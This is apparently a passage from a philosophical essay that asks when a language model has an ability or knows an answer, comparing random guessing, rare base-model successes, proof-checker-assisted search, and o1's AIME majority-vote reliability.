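All three questions have the same answers for the random guesser as for the base model. To tell the two apart, we have to look at how each one produced its correct answers. The guesser's answers don't depend on the problem, so on Harding and Sharadin's account the guesser isn't trying to solve it. The guesser also adds no information, because an answer key that picks the correct guess out of 1,000 supplies all 10 bits needed to specify a number from 0 to 999.

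The base model's rare successes depend on the problem, as did the sound chains of thought that Yue and colleagues found when they checked outputs by hand. The model still lacks the ability in any ordinary context on Jaster's account, and a user who gets a correct answer from it has been lucky. Harding and Sharadin's account could still credit it with the ability, because a different prompt or sampling method might make it reliable. Karan and Du changed only the sampling method for base models and roughly matched the single-answer accuracy of a leading reinforcement learning method. Those base models already had much of the ability that reinforcement learning seems to add if the sampling method counts as a background condition, but not if it counts as part of a new system. A model that succeeds this rarely can fairly be said to contain the means to reach the solution, but not to know it.

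A system that combines the same base model with a proof checker almost always finds a proof within 5,000 attempts. The system passes Jaster's test if the relevant situations include that budget, and the proofs it submits are not lucky in the sense that matters for knowledge. The checker does not make the model itself more dependable. This case requires a problem whose solution Lean can check, so it doesn't apply to a research report or a medical diagnosis.

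The reasoning model, like o1 on the 2024 AIME, clearly has a general ability to solve AIME problems on both Jaster's account and Harding and Sharadin's, unless the context demands near-perfect reliability. This doesn't show that it knows the answer to a particular problem, because o1's 74% is an average across problems. If o1 had a 74% chance on every problem, a majority vote over 64 attempts would almost always have been right on all 30, but it was right on about 25. So o1 gave the right answer to some problems dependably enough that we could reasonably say it knew it, while its most common answer to about five was wrong. A user who sees one answer can't tell which kind of problem it belongs to, and asking again won't reveal a mistake if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.
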